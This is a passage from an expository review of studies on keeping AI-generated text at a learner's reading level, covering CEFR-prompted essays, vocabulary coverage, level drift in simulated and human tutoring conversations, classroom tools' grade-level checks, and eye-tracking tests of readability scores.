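### Arabic essays

Rabih and colleagues' study of Arabic essays seems to show much better control over CEFR levels, with an agreement of 0.99 between requested and predicted levels. According to the abstract, this figure came from a prompt that listed suitable vocabulary, but in the tables it belongs to a prompt that described suitable sentence structures. The two prompts with vocabulary lists scored 0.93 and 0.91, and one that only named the level scored 0.83. Rabih and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o built its sentences around the listed words, which made the grammar less natural.

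The 0.99 is a cosine similarity between two patterns of average scores, not the share of essays written at the right level. A readability model scored each essay on a 19-level Arabic scale. The researchers averaged the scores for each CEFR level and compared the pattern of averages with the pattern in a set of reference essays. Because the comparison uses averages, essays that are too hard can cancel out essays that are too easy. Cosine similarity also ignores the size of the differences, so the levels could be half as far apart as they should be and still score 1.

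A broader comparison of about 40 features, such as sentence length and parts of speech, shows a problem at B1 that the average hides. With the best prompt, the similarity was at least 0.84 for every level except B1, where it was −0.23. When asked for B1, GPT-4o wrote essays that looked more like B2.

The reference essays are also a weak standard. Of the 3,428 essays, 3,220 were synthetic, including all those for A1 and C2, so the study largely compares one set of machine-written essays with another. University students wrote the other 208, and the CEFR labels on those essays describe how well the students write. Most learners can read harder texts than they can write, so an essay typical of a B1 writer may be too easy for a B1 reader.

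### Vocabulary in four languages

*Right at My Level* looks up each content word in a graded vocabulary list and reports coverage, the share of words at or below the learner's level, instead of guessing the level of the whole text. Anyone can check the score by looking at the words that didn't count toward it. The study used lists for English, Japanese, Korean and Chinese, and asked models to replace every word above the level without omitting anything.

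At the lowest level, rewriting raised average coverage by 22.4 percentage points in English but by only 11.8 in Japanese, 10.3 in Korean and 9.3 in Chinese. GPT-5.2, the newest model tested, reached 45.1 percent in English. The models ran without the extended reasoning that most of them offer, which might have helped them check their words.

The researchers then trained a model with only four billion parameters by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several answers and training favours those with the highest rewards. They rewarded answers for coverage, keeping the meaning and reading naturally. The model's coverage in English averaged 66.9 percent over the two lowest levels, compared with 59.1 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 52.4 for GPT-5.2. In Chinese it averaged 66.1 percent, compared with 48.6 for Gemini and 31.0 for GPT-5.2.

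Some of this gain is circular, because training rewarded the same coverage score that the researchers report. Training also rewarded the meaning score. The researchers used different models to judge naturalness, and the English naturalness score at the two lowest levels fell from 83.7 before training to 77.0 after it. No learners read the texts, and *Right at My Level* acknowledges that testing whether the method helps them may require long-term studies with people.

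Coverage ignores grammar, and it gives a word with several meanings the level of the easiest one, so "run" counts as easy even in "a run on the bank". It also doesn't measure the meaning lost when a word is replaced. One of the originals is about pigeon photography, invented in 1907 by the German apothecary Julius Neubronner, who also used pigeons to deliver medications. In the trained model's A2 version, he is "a man named Julius Neubronner from Germany" who used pigeons to carry medicine. The words are easier, but without "apothecary" or a simple substitute such as "he sold medicine", the reader no longer learns why he had medicine to send.

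## Keeping to a learner's level through a conversation

The systems in the competition could write many versions of a paragraph and submit the best one, but a model that chats with a learner has to reply within seconds and stay at the same level from one reply to the next. Level drift occurs when a model stops keeping to the requested level as a conversation goes on. Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan (2025) looked for it in simulated Spanish lessons in *Alignment Drift in CEFR-prompted LLMs for Interactive Spanish Tutoring*.

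### Spanish lessons with a simulated student

They tested four small, freely available models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Each model played both tutor and student, with a separate chat history for each role. The tutor's system prompt (its standing instructions at the start of the chat) gave the learner's level as A1, B1 or C1, described what such a learner can do, and instructed the tutor to limit its grammar and vocabulary to that level. The student's prompt said only that it was learning Spanish from a teacher and didn't give a level, so even a simulated beginner could write fluent Spanish.

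The student opened every dialogue with "Hola", and each dialogue lasted nine rounds. There were 30 dialogues for each model and level, 360 in total. Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan scored only the tutor's messages, using three Spanish readability formulas, message length, the distance between grammatically linked words, and how predictable the wording was to another language model.

On the readability formulas, the tutors' messages began in the right order, with A1 easiest and C1 hardest. They then became harder at all three levels, and the differences between the levels shrank. The main exception was Gemma, whose B1 messages suddenly became easier near the end. Messages also grew longer at every level, and their lengths converged. The results for grammar and predictability were less consistent.

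The following averages cover whole dialogues. They come from the Fernández Huerta formula, a Spanish version of Flesch Reading Ease (higher is easier).

| Tutor | A1 | B1 | C1 | Gap between A1 and C1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 95.8 | 88.2 | 80.2 | 15.6 |
| Gemma | 97.3 | 93.0 | 80.5 | 16.8 |
| Mistral | 92.1 | 86.6 | 79.2 | 13.0 |
| Qwen | 100.5 | 91.8 | 88.2 | 12.3 |

These figures make the prompts look successful. Every row is in the right order, and B1 and C1 both differ significantly from A1 for all four models. But the statistical model behind them ignores the turn number, so it can't detect drift. Suppose two tutors both have Llama's averages, one steady and one drifting. The scores for individual messages here are invented:

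| Message | Steady tutor, A1 | Steady tutor, C1 | Drifting tutor, A1 | Drifting tutor, C1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.8 | 80.2 | 107.8 | 84.2 |
| 5 | 95.8 | 80.2 | 95.8 | 80.2 |
| 9 | 95.8 | 80.2 | 83.8 | 76.2 |

If the drifting tutor's scores change evenly from message to message, both tutors have an average gap of 15.6. But the drifting tutor's gap falls from 23.6 to 7.6, and its last message to the beginner is slightly harder than its first message to the advanced learner. Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan's graphs of scores by turn show the actual drift, which can't be seen in the averages.

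Messages can also be in the right order of difficulty and still be at the wrong level. Llama's average message for an advanced learner scored in the 80s, which one conversion table matches to Spanish children of 10 or 11, so it was about as hard as a fifth-grade text. The conversion is rough, because the formula wasn't designed for short chat messages or foreign learners. Messages for A1 learners averaged between 93 and 163 tokens, depending on the model, which is a lot for someone who reads a single phrase at a time.

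### A fading prompt or a fluent student?

Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan describe the drift as a return to the model's unconstrained behaviour, as if the system prompt had lost its effect. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, found some evidence of this loss in older models. They had two copies of a chatbot talk for eight rounds under different instructions, such as always replying in French, and tested at each round whether one copy still followed its instructions. On average over 200 conversations, that copy followed them less and less as the rounds went on.

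In a smaller model of the same family, they also measured attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier token when it writes the next one. The share of attention on the system prompt dropped sharply from one turn to the next. This drop doesn't prove that falling attention causes drift, but increasing attention to the prompt helped the chatbot follow it.

The other explanation is that tutor and student adapt to each other. Li and colleagues found signs of this too, as the chatbot gradually began to follow instructions given only to its partner. In *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner*, Kandra, Demberg and Koller (2025) gave copies of GPT-4o different speaking styles and paired them for 124 conversations about what makes a good day. They took grammatical structures from the second half of a conversation and checked whether the partner had used them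 in the first half. For a structure of average frequency, the odds that the partner had used it were about 22 percent higher than the odds for a speaker in an unrelated conversation. In human telephone calls, they were about 26 percent higher.

The comparison with unrelated conversations matters because two speakers can become more alike without influencing each other if both drift from their assigned styles. Kandra and colleagues also followed one pair of styles through 506 conversations and found that their grammar gradually converged, but this could have happened only because the prompts' influence faded.

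The Spanish experiment can't show whether the tutor drifted because it stopped following its prompt or because it imitated the student. The student was a copy of the tutor with no instructions about level, so it presumably wrote in something close to the model's default style, and either cause would move the tutor towards that style. Part of the change may have neither cause, since a conversation that starts with "Hola" can hardly become simpler.

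With real beginners, the explanations predict opposite results. A beginner's Spanish will not become fluent in nine rounds, so a tutor that adapts to its partner should keep its language simple, while a tutor whose prompt is losing influence should still become harder to understand. Real learners would also change their style less than a simulated student does. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026) reports that in real chats with language models, people adapt to the model less than the model adapts to them. Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan nevertheless expect similar drift with human students, because models also come to follow their system prompts less closely in conversations with real users in other fields.

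A good experiment would give the same tutor three partners: human beginners, a simulated student with no assigned level, and a fixed script of beginner's messages. The script can't adapt, so any drift with it would have to come from the tutor. In half of the conversations, a program would repeat the requested level before every reply. If the repetition stopped the drift with all three partners, fading would be the likely cause. If the tutor drifted only with the simulated student, adaptation would be the likely cause. Human learners could also report which messages they didn't understand.

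### Six learners of Japanese

Jin, Dugan and Callison-Burch (2025), in *Toward Beginner-Friendly LLMs for Language Learning*, did test tutors on human learners. They compared four ways of keeping a Japanese conversation partner simple, all with the model Qwen2.5-72B:

- A simple prompt described the learner's level in a word or two, such as "absolute beginner".
- A detailed prompt added a description of the level, a sample dialogue and 100 expressions the learner knew.
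- Overgeneration produced five replies, and a program chose the one with the smallest estimated share of words above the learner's level.
- FUDGE, a method from 2021, controlled the difficulty of each reply while the model was writing it.

FUDGE resembles the steering by Flesch-Kincaid grade that Bialik and Cummings tested, but with a trained predictor in place of the formula. The tutor model scores its 50 likeliest next tokens. A small second model looks at the unfinished sentence with each candidate added and scores how well the finished sentence is likely to match the learner's level. In the study with learners, a program combined the two:

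new score = 0.8 × level score + 0.2 × tutor model's score

Six university students, five of them at roughly A1 or A2, each had a six-turn spoken conversation with every version, without knowing which version was which. After each reply, they marked the words they didn't understand and reported whether they understood it overall. After each conversation, they rated it from 1 to 10.

| Method | Replies understood | Words not understood | Effort | Naturalness |
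|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 39.4% | 17.2% | 5.17 | 5.67 |
| Detailed prompt | 58.3% | 11.0% | 5.00 | 6.50 |
| Overgeneration | 58.3% | 12.1% | 5.83 | 7.50 |
| FUDGE | 83.3% | 8.0% | 4.67 | 7.33 |

Jin and colleagues emphasise the rise from 39.4 to 83.3 percent over the simple prompt, but a developer could easily write the detailed prompt instead. Compared with the detailed prompt, FUDGE raised the number of replies understood from 21 to 30 out of 36. This is still a large gain, though it comes from only six people judging their own understanding. The evidence on effort is much weaker, because FUDGE's advantage over the simple prompt totals three points across all six learners.

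Learners understood far fewer of the detailed prompt's replies than of FUDGE's, but two automatic measures, a classifier of Japanese difficulty and a Japanese readability formula, rated the detailed prompt's replies the most suitable of the four.

Jin and colleagues propose a better measure, the token miss rate, the share of words in a reply above the learner's level. They report that it correlated at 0.78 with learners' failure to understand, and suggest that it could sometimes replace human testing. But in the study with learners, they calculated the rate from words the learners themselves had marked, so the correlation is between two reports by the same person about the same reply. It doesn't show that a rate calculated from vocabulary lists, as in their simulated conversations, would predict understanding equally well.

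The prompted tutors drifted in these conversations too, while the share of difficult words in FUDGE's replies stayed low. The learners were real people and mostly beginners, so a tutor can evidently drift without a fluent student to imitate. This supports the idea that models return to their default style, but the evidence is weak because each method had only six replies at each turn.

The subject of the conversation may also matter. In one example, the tutor's Japanese became harder once the learner asked for recommendations. Jin and colleagues suspect that such requests trigger patterns learned in training, such as listing recommended items. FUDGE would help in either case, because it checks every token and doesn't depend on the model continuing to follow an instruction. But it needs access to the model's scores for possible next tokens, which many commercial models don't provide in full.

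### Repeating the level

The simplest remedy for a fading prompt is to repeat it. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) tested reminders on models that played customers with a goal, such as changing a flight. They measured how much each model's word choices differed from GPT-4.1's. The difference levelled off, and reminders at turns 4 and 7 generally reduced it, though some models drifted again afterwards. If reading level behaves the same way, A1 and C1 tutors might settle at a small difference instead of becoming identical, but nine rounds are too few to tell.

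In *Retcon*, Kogan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) rewrote the conversation history before each reply. Their program measures the CEFR level of earlier messages and inserts an instruction before each one requesting that level, so the conversation becomes a set of examples of how to follow the instruction. They tested this with an old Gemini model and ten prewritten English conversations, stopping after 0 to 20 messages to request a reply at a given level.

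Kogan and colleagues found an error (RMSE, as in the TSAR competition) of 1.27 levels when the only instruction came just before the new reply. Labelling the earlier messages reduced it to 0.91, and adding four labelled sample conversations reduced it to 0.74, so the instruction alone was not enough for accurate control. Each of these errors combines conversations of all lengths, so the results don't show whether the error grew as the conversation went on.

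The evaluation is also circular because the same classifier labelled the messages and scored the replies. In one example, campers without matches discuss a two-hour hike to the car that would end after dark. The model's A1 reply is "Dark?", which gets a perfect score for level but gives a learner little to respond to.

*Towards Reducing Foreign Language Anxiety Using Level-Appropriate Embodied Conversational Agents* (2026) describes a tutor that revises each reply until a classifier accepts it, and keeps only the accepted version in its memory. If models imitate their own earlier messages, this should help the tutor stay at the learner's level, because it has no rejected drafts to copy.

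### Training the tutor

Models can also be trained to control difficulty. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Language Difficulty in Dialogues with Linguistic Features*, trained models on textbook dialogues labelled with 11 features, such as sentence structure and the share of simple words. The trained models controlled difficulty more finely than a prompted one, whose A1 and A2 replies were almost equally hard. But each test covered a single reply from a conversation, so the tests could not detect drift across turns.

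*TACT* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, August 2026) trains a tutor to choose a suitable teaching move, such as giving a hint, correcting a mistake or carrying on. In one lesson, a learner describes the chance of rolling a double six as "low". The teacher offers a sentence with a gap for the learner to complete, while the untrained model writes the whole sentence and asks the learner to repeat it. Both replies use easy words, but only the teacher's leaves the learner something to work out.

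Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, on real online English lessons, and then with reinforcement learning, using a judge model to score its replies. On 78 test contexts, the trained model's average score rose from 0.629 to 0.832 out of 1, about the same as the much larger qwen3.7-max (0.829). The same judge model provided both the rewards and the test scores, using the same five criteria, so this result is partly circular. The criterion called "cognitive load" measures only the judge's opinion of whether a reply is short and focused.

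Fifty learners also had a short conversation with each of four tutors without knowing which was which. They gave the trained model an average of 5.54 out of 7 for its teaching, compared with 5.15 for the untrained one and 5.47 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The ratings covered guidance, support, encouragement and help with self-correction, but not whether the English was at the right level. No learners in the training lessons were below B1, so TACT offers little evidence about beginners.

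| Study | Method | Conversation tested | Level over the turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan | System prompt | Nine rounds with a simulated student | Levels converged |
| Jin and colleagues | FUDGE | Six turns with human learners | No clear drift |
| Kogan and colleagues | Labels on earlier messages | One reply after up to 20 scripted messages | Not reported |
| Xu and colleagues | Training on text features | One reply | Not tested |
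| Yang and colleagues | Training on teaching moves | At least five learner turns | Not tested |

All of these conversations are short compared with a real lesson. One example in the TACT study comes from turn 125 of an online English class.

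## Grade-level checks on classroom AI tools

Many teachers use language models through products for schools, which add a company's own instructions to a general model. Schwartz (2026) reports in *More Kids Are Learning to Read on AI-Generated Text* that, according to MagicSchool, more than 180,000 educators used one such product, the company's Text Rewriter, in the past year. Researchers have hardly studied how well these tools work.

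In 2025, Linling Shen and her co-researchers asked six models and tools, including one designed for educators, to write passages for grades 3 and 9. *Using AI-Generated Text in Reading Class?* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that the passages were several grades too hard at both levels. Shen told Schwartz that newer models do better, but only with a long list of constraints. School products are supposed to save teachers from writing such a list.

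An outside group tested this in another MagicSchool tool, the Informational Texts Generator. Two MagicSchool employees replied in April 2026 in *How we evaluate and improve grade-level alignment in MagicSchool* (Rohlfs and O'Keefe, 2026). They don't name the group, so the details of its test come from MagicSchool.

### Fourteen out of forty

The testers gave the tool 100 prompts for third-grade content and had a model judge rate the passages. The judge rated 52 of the 60 social studies passages (87 percent) as on level, but only 14 of the 40 science passages (35 percent). Overall, 66 percent were on level.

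With only 40 science prompts, the measured rate of 35 percent could differ greatly from the true rate by chance. The standard error of a share p from n cases is √(p(1 − p)/n), so here it is √(0.35 × 0.65 ÷ 40), or about 7.5 percentage points. Two standard errors each way give a rough 95 percent interval of 20 to 50 percent. Wilson's method, which is more accurate for small samples, gives 22 to 50 percent for science and 76 to 93 percent for social studies. These intervals are far apart, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap between the subjects, but the true rate for science could easily be one in four or nearly one in two.

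These intervals assume that the prompts resemble a random sample of what third-grade teachers ask for. They also take the judge's ratings as correct.

### The company's reply

Rohlfs and O'Keefe accept that the findings were "directionally correct" and that science for younger pupils is the hardest case. They object mainly to the size of the test. MagicSchool ran about 12,000 evaluations of nine tools, with several runs per prompt and three ways of prompting, one of them copied from the original test. The Informational Texts Generator was among the weakest of the nine. Other tools, which pupils use themselves, were on level 70 to 100 percent of the time. Passages that missed the target level were usually one grade band too hard.

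Repeated runs are an improvement, because one passage is weak evidence of what the same prompt will produce next time. But the better results from other tools don't help a teacher who uses the Informational Texts Generator, the obvious choice for someone who needs an informational text. MagicSchool also used the same Learning Commons rubric as the original testers. If the judge tends to rate science passages too high, collecting 12,000 ratings instead of 100 won't correct the error.

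### How the judge chooses a grade

Learning Commons makes evaluation tools for companies that sell educational software. Rohlfs and O'Keefe call the measure its "Readability Rubric", by which they presumably mean the Grade Level Appropriateness Evaluator, the one that gives a text an overall grade band. According to Learning Commons' *About this evaluator*, the first version, from September 2025, ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Learning Commons has published the prompt, which gives the model four steps:

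1. Calculate the text's word count and Flesch-Kincaid grade, and get a first grade band from them.
2. Rate the text's structure, language, purpose and knowledge demands, each on a four-point scale from slightly to exceedingly complex.
3. Decide at which grade a pupil would have enough background knowledge to understand it.
4. Start from the band in step 1, refine it using steps 2 and 3, and consider whether younger pupils could manage the text with help.

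The second and third steps cover much that a formula can't. A judge that follows them might notice that the geometry explanation of the Moon's phases is harder than the calendar one. But the formula still comes first, and the model has to count the syllables itself. The word counts don't help distinguish third-grade passages from those for grades 4–5, because the guideline is 200 to 800 words for both grades 2–3 and grades 4–5.

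In a sample output from Learning Commons, the judge rates a 141-word text at grades 9–10, with the explanation that its Flesch-Kincaid grade of 10.7 "aligns perfectly" with the other evidence. That explanation sounds more certain than the evidence allows, because 10.7 fits either of the top two bands in Achieve the Core's ranges, and the text is much shorter than the 500 to 1,500 words the prompt gives as a guideline for grades 9–10.

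The evaluator's scores can also vary from run to run, especially in borderline cases, according to Learning Commons' *Introduction*, which warns against using them without human review for high-stakes decisions such as placing pupils. Learning Commons recommends running the evaluator three times and taking a vote. Suppose it puts a passage in the right band on 80 percent of runs and in the next band up on the rest. If the runs are independent, a majority of three will be right about 90 percent of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896). For a borderline passage that it gets right on only 40 percent of runs, the vote will be right about 35 percent of the time. Voting makes ratings more consistent, including wrong ratings when the evaluator usually errs in one direction.

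A bigger change came on 27 August 2026, when Learning Commons switched the evaluator to Gemini 3.6 Flash and raised its temperature (a setting for how random a model's output is) from 0.25 to 1. The release history in Learning Commons' *Grade Level Appropriateness* lists only "minor prompt updates". Learning Commons warns that a different configuration will give different results, so if MagicSchool's rate went up between April and October, part of the rise could come from the change to the evaluator.

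### Eighty-six texts

Learning Commons tested the first version on 86 texts with known grade bands. The evaluator got 70 of them right, or 81 percent. Learning Commons gives the results for each band:

| Grade band | Correct | Texts |
|---|---|---|
| K–1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2–3 | 8 | 9 |
| 4–5 | 11 | 11 |
| 6–8 | 10 | 15 |
| 9–10 | 19 | 22 |
| 11 to college and career readiness | 17 | 24 |

The judge was tested on only nine texts in the 2–3 band, which includes third grade. It rated eight of them correctly, or 89 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 57 to 98 percent. If its true accuracy is about 89 percent, a tool whose passages all suited third graders would score about 89 percent, so the 87 percent in social studies may be as good a result as this judge can reliably detect. The 35 percent in science is much too low to explain this way, unless the judge is less accurate in science.

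The evaluator also gives one band for independent reading of each text and may add an alternative, usually a lower band in which pupils could manage the text with help. Learning Commons counted an answer as correct if either band matched the experts' label, although its *Accuracy* defines overall accuracy as an exact match with that label. The simple comparison prompt apparently allowed only one answer, and it averaged about 50 percent. Some of the evaluator's advantage may therefore come from the second answer.

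The same rule could make a large difference to MagicSchool's science score. If the judge rates a passage as 4–5 for independent reading and 2–3 with help, the validation test would count that rating as correct for a second- or third-grade text. But in a test of whether a tool wrote for third graders, the same passage would count as too hard if the testers looked only at the independent-reading band. Rohlfs and O'Keefe don't explain which rule the testers used. Since most misses were one band too high, many of the failed passages may have had 2–3 as their alternative.

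The validation texts were written by people and came from the exemplars in the Common Core standards and from the CLEAR corpus. The exemplars have been public for years with their grade bands attached, so Gemini may have seen some of the answers in training. The evaluator is meant to grade passages written by models, so its 81 percent accuracy on human writing may not hold for those passages. Learning Commons still gave that figure in July 2026, and its page on the August version has no new one.

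### Asking teachers which text is easier

To build better evidence, Learning Commons is having teachers label texts from the CLEAR corpus, a set of nearly 5,000 excerpts that the education nonprofit CommonLit and Georgia State University released in 2021. According to Learning Commons, each excerpt has a Flesch-Kincaid grade and an "easiness" score based on teachers' ratings. For the easiness scores, teachers compared excerpts in pairs, which is simpler than assigning a grade, and a Bradley-Terry model turned their choices into scores.

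The model gives each text a positive number for how easy it is to read. If texts A and B have the numbers a and b, the chance that a teacher will call A easier is a ÷ (a + b). Suppose 9 of 12 teachers call A easier than B, and 8 of 12 call B easier than C. The first result means a is three times b, and the second means b is twice c. Setting c to 1 makes b equal to 2 and a equal to 6. The model then predicts that 6 ÷ (6 + 1), or 86 percent, of teachers would find A easier than C, even though nobody compared the two.

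Easiness scores based on teachers' judgments are an efficient way to put thousands of texts in order, but the scores are only relative. Doubling all of them would leave every prediction the same. A score therefore can't show that a text suits third grade until someone ties the scale to readers or to texts of known level. The scores also reflect what teachers expect pupils to find easy, and a whole group of teachers can be wrong about that.

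### Weighing one teacher against another

Learning Commons first picked excerpts with a Flesch-Kincaid grade of roughly 3 to 4 from the corpus. Literacy experts then rated some of them for sentence structure and vocabulary, and agreed on about 80 "gold" examples for each grade. Teachers with at least two years' experience at the grade had to do well on these examples before they could label more excerpts. This produced more than 200 labelled excerpts, with at least 50 at each of four levels of complexity.

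Choosing excerpts by FK grade takes little work, and it gives teachers texts that differ in ways the formula doesn't measure. But it also leaves out every text that suits third graders despite a high FK grade. Many science texts may fall into this group. "Evaporation" has five syllables, so a 100-word passage that uses it five times scores about 2.4 grades higher than it would if the word had one syllable. Each use raises the score, even though a child who learns the word in the first sentence doesn't have to learn it again.

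Teachers often disagree about a text, and some are more careful than others. The Dawid-Skene method allows for this by estimating each person's error rate along with the right labels. For example, an excerpt might be either moderately or very complex, with even odds before anyone rates it. Ana, who is right 90 percent of the time, calls it very complex. Ben and Cara, who are each right 60 percent of the time, call it moderately complex.

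If the excerpt is very complex, the chance of these three answers is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.144. If it is moderately complex, the chance is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.036. The first is four times the second, so there is an 80 percent chance that the excerpt is very complex, and Ana's answer outweighs the other two.

The teachers' error rates are unknown at the start, so the method begins with a provisional label for each text, such as the majority's choice, and checks how often each teacher agrees with those labels. It uses the resulting error rates to revise the labels, then repeats both steps until the results stop changing. The full version allows for teachers who are better at spotting some levels than others. The method works well when teachers make different mistakes. But if most of them underestimate how hard pronouns are for eight-year-olds, it will treat their shared mistake as the truth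 and give less weight to anyone who disagrees. Learning Commons acknowledges that only a limited number of people rated each excerpt, which also makes the error rates less certain.

Developers use these labels to build and check model judges. *Four Shifts Toward Improving Reliability and Validity* (2026) warns that a model trained on inconsistent labels may reproduce the inconsistency. It may also predict the annotators' choices very accurately without helping anyone learn. So far the Learning Commons labels cover only sentence structure and vocabulary, for grades 3 and 4, so they can't yet show whether the grade-level evaluator chooses the right overall band. The main evidence for that is still the 86 texts.

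### How well model judges match people

In *Measuring and Modifying the Readability of English Texts with GPT-4*, Trott and Rivière (2024) asked GPT-4 Turbo, a general-purpose model, to rate excerpts for readability without showing it any examples. Its ratings correlated at 0.76 with the teachers' CLEAR scores, better than the traditional formulas did. In *Beyond Flesch-Kincaid*, Rooein and colleagues (2024) had models answer questions about a text and found that adding the answers to formula-type measures improved predictions of the text's educational level.

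Both studies used models that are long out of date, and today's are probably better judges. But, as with the formulas, a high correlation across a varied corpus doesn't show that a judge can tell neighbouring grades apart. The Learning Commons figures are more useful because they count correct bands. The simple prompt's accuracy varied greatly with the model and temperature, and the detailed prompt was much more accurate, even allowing for its second guess.

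Agreement with teachers is also only one standard. Model judges have done less well when tested against readers' eye movements, which the next section covers.

A judge model may also be biased toward its own style. MagicSchool uses several models, including Gemini, and picks one for each tool. If Gemini wrote the passages in the disputed test, it was judging its own writing and may have rated it as easier to read than people would. Having another company's model judge the same passages would be a simple way to check.

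### Is science harder, or only rated harder?

Rohlfs and O'Keefe blame the science results on the specialised vocabulary that the science standards require. The rubric tends to count such vocabulary against a passage because it rates any text that needs discipline-specific knowledge as at least "moderately complex". That is reasonable if the text assumes the child already knows the words, but less so if it teaches them.

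Human authors also have trouble keeping science passages at grade level. *COGENT* (2025), which compares machine-written science passages with human-written ones, reports that the human passages were slightly above their target grades, and that difficulty rose sharply at grade 3, when science lessons move from observing and sorting things to more abstract ideas. A plain prompt did worse, producing grade 1 passages that read like grade 3 or 4. So the MagicSchool tool may well have written science that was too hard, but a 100 percent pass rate is probably the wrong standard. The testers could have run the evaluator on forty passages from third-grade science books. If 80 percent had passed, the tool's 35 percent pass rate would be a serious failure, but if only half had, much of the problem would lie with the evaluator or with third-grade science itself.

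### Targets for sentence length

MagicSchool responded by adding sentence-length targets to its tools' instructions. The targets are 8 to 10 words per sentence for kindergarten to grade 2, 12 to 15 for grades 3 to 5, and 18 to 20 for grades 6 to 8. MagicSchool also added a preference for one-syllable words for kindergarten to grade 2 and limits on longer words for grades 3 to 5. The table shows the FK grades that would result if words averaged 1.3 syllables (fairly short) or 1.5 (longer).

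| MagicSchool's grades | Words per sentence | FK grade, shorter words | FK grade, longer words |
|---|---|---|---|
| K–2 | 8–10 | 2.9–3.7 | 5.2–6.0 |
| 3–5 | 12–15 | 4.4–5.6 | 6.8–8.0 |
| 6–8 | 18–20 | 6.8–7.6 | 9.1–9.9 |

A passage that meets MagicSchool's targets may still be too hard to pass the evaluator's check. MagicSchool groups third grade with fifth, while the evaluator groups it with second. Achieve the Core's FK range for grades 2–3 ends at 5.34. A third-grade passage with 15-word sentences would exceed that even with the shorter words, and one with the longer words would exceed it at any sentence length in MagicSchool's range. To bring a science passage into the FK range, the model would have to remove long words, including some that are central to the lesson.

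Even if the targets raise the ratings, they may not help children. Shorter sentences lower the FK grade, which is the evaluator's first signal, and the lowest level on its language scale includes "mainly simple sentences". The geometry explanation of the Moon's phases averages just over ten words per sentence, within a fraction of a word of the target for kindergarten to grade 2. The evaluator's questions about knowledge might reveal that the idea is too advanced, but the new targets wouldn't.

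Grade-level checks should still prevent the worst failures. In a small comparison by its competitor QuestionWell, MagicSchool's seventh-grade passage on plate tectonics included a 118-word sentence, which is too long for that grade. MagicSchool also checks its output for qualities including cohesion, vocabulary and factual accuracy, which could catch a passage that has been chopped into fragments.

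The company retested its weakest tools before releasing the changes, and its charts show higher on-level rates in both subjects. If it used the same evaluator, the retest is mildly circular. Learning Commons encourages developers to use the evaluator to find and fix passages that are too hard. Learning Commons (2026) also describes how another company, Eduaide, built the evaluator into the editor where teachers prepare materials. Teachers may find the feedback useful, but revising a passage until it passes creates the same circularity.

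MagicSchool could get independent evidence fairly cheaply by showing third-grade teachers pairs of passages from before and after the change, in random order, and asking which their pupils would understand better. A Bradley-Terry model could then estimate from their answers how much the new instructions had helped, in the teachers' opinion. The teachers would also notice if shortening the sentences had removed the explanation.

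## Testing readability scores against eye movements

Teachers who compare two passages are predicting how pupils will read them. With an eye tracker, researchers can measure how smoothly people actually read a passage and check whether a readability score predicts it. In a study accepted for publication in July 2026, Gruteke Klein and colleagues had data from 638 adults who read news paragraphs in either an original or a simplified version. They compared the readers' eye movements with scores from formulas, school products and language models, and found that most of the scores were poor predictors.

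### What an eye tracker records

Researchers call each rest of the eyes on a word a fixation and each jump back to an earlier word a regression. A fixation typically lasts about a quarter of a second. The study relies mainly on three measures:

- Total fixation time is how long the eyes rest on a word, including later visits to it. The average leaves out skipped words.
- Skip rate is the share of words on which the eyes never rest.
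- Regression rate is the number of backward jumps per word.

Suppose someone reads a ten-word sentence, skips three words, spends 1,750 milliseconds on the other seven and jumps back once. The total fixation time averages 250 milliseconds per fixated word, the skip rate is 0.3 and the regression rate is 0.1. We would expect an easier version of the sentence to produce shorter fixations, more skipping and fewer regressions.

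### Thirty articles in two versions

The texts were 30 *Guardian* articles, containing 162 paragraphs, from a website for English teachers. The website's staff had rewritten each article for elementary learners, relying on experience rather than a formula. Their rewriting shortened the average paragraph from 120 words to 97 and the average sentence from 20.8 words to 16.9.

The readers come from two datasets. OneStop has 360 native English speakers, and OneStopL2 has 278 people who between them have ten other native languages. Each person read 54 paragraphs, half of them simplified, and answered a multiple-choice question after each one. Half of the native speakers and, according to *Language Proficiency Assessment from Eye Movements in Naturalistic Passage Reading* (2026), 124 of the others also saw the question beforehand, so they could search for the answer. On average, 106 people read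 each version of a paragraph. The data cover 3.7 million word readings, counting a word once for each person who had it on the screen.

Simplifying the articles made them easier to read. In an earlier version of the study, *Readability Formulas, Systems and LLMs are Poor Predictors of Reading Ease*, Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues (2025) report that total fixation time fell by 12 milliseconds per word for native speakers and by 32 for non-native speakers. Reading speed rose significantly for 42 percent of native speakers and 66 percent of non-native speakers. Native speakers' comprehension hardly changed, so comprehension scores alone would not have shown that simplification helped them.

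### Correlating two changes

Gruteke Klein and colleagues tested each readability score in three steps:

1. For each text, they subtracted the simplified version's score from the original's.
2. They did the same with the readers' average fixation time, skip rate or regression rate.
3. They correlated the two sets of differences over all the texts.

The result is 1 if the differences rise in exact proportion and 0 if they have no linear relationship. Here is the calculation for the FK grade, with four invented texts:

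| Subject | FK grade, original | FK grade, simplified | Change | Fixation time, original (ms) | Fixation time, simplified (ms) | Change (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lost dog | 6 | 5 | 1 | 215 | 210 | 5 |
| A football match | 8 | 6 | 2 | 240 | 220 | 20 |
| An election | 12 | 8 | 4 | 260 | 250 | 10 |
| A bank merger | 15 | 10 | 5 | 290 | 275 | 15 |

The changes in grade average 3 and differ from that average by −2, −1, 1 and 2. The changes in fixation time average 12.5 and differ from it by −7.5, 7.5, −2.5 and 2.5. Multiplying each pair of differences and adding the products gives 10. The squared differences add up to 10 for the grades and 125 for the times, so the correlation is 10 ÷ √(10 × 125), or 0.28. Fixation time improved most for the football article, although its grade fell by only two.

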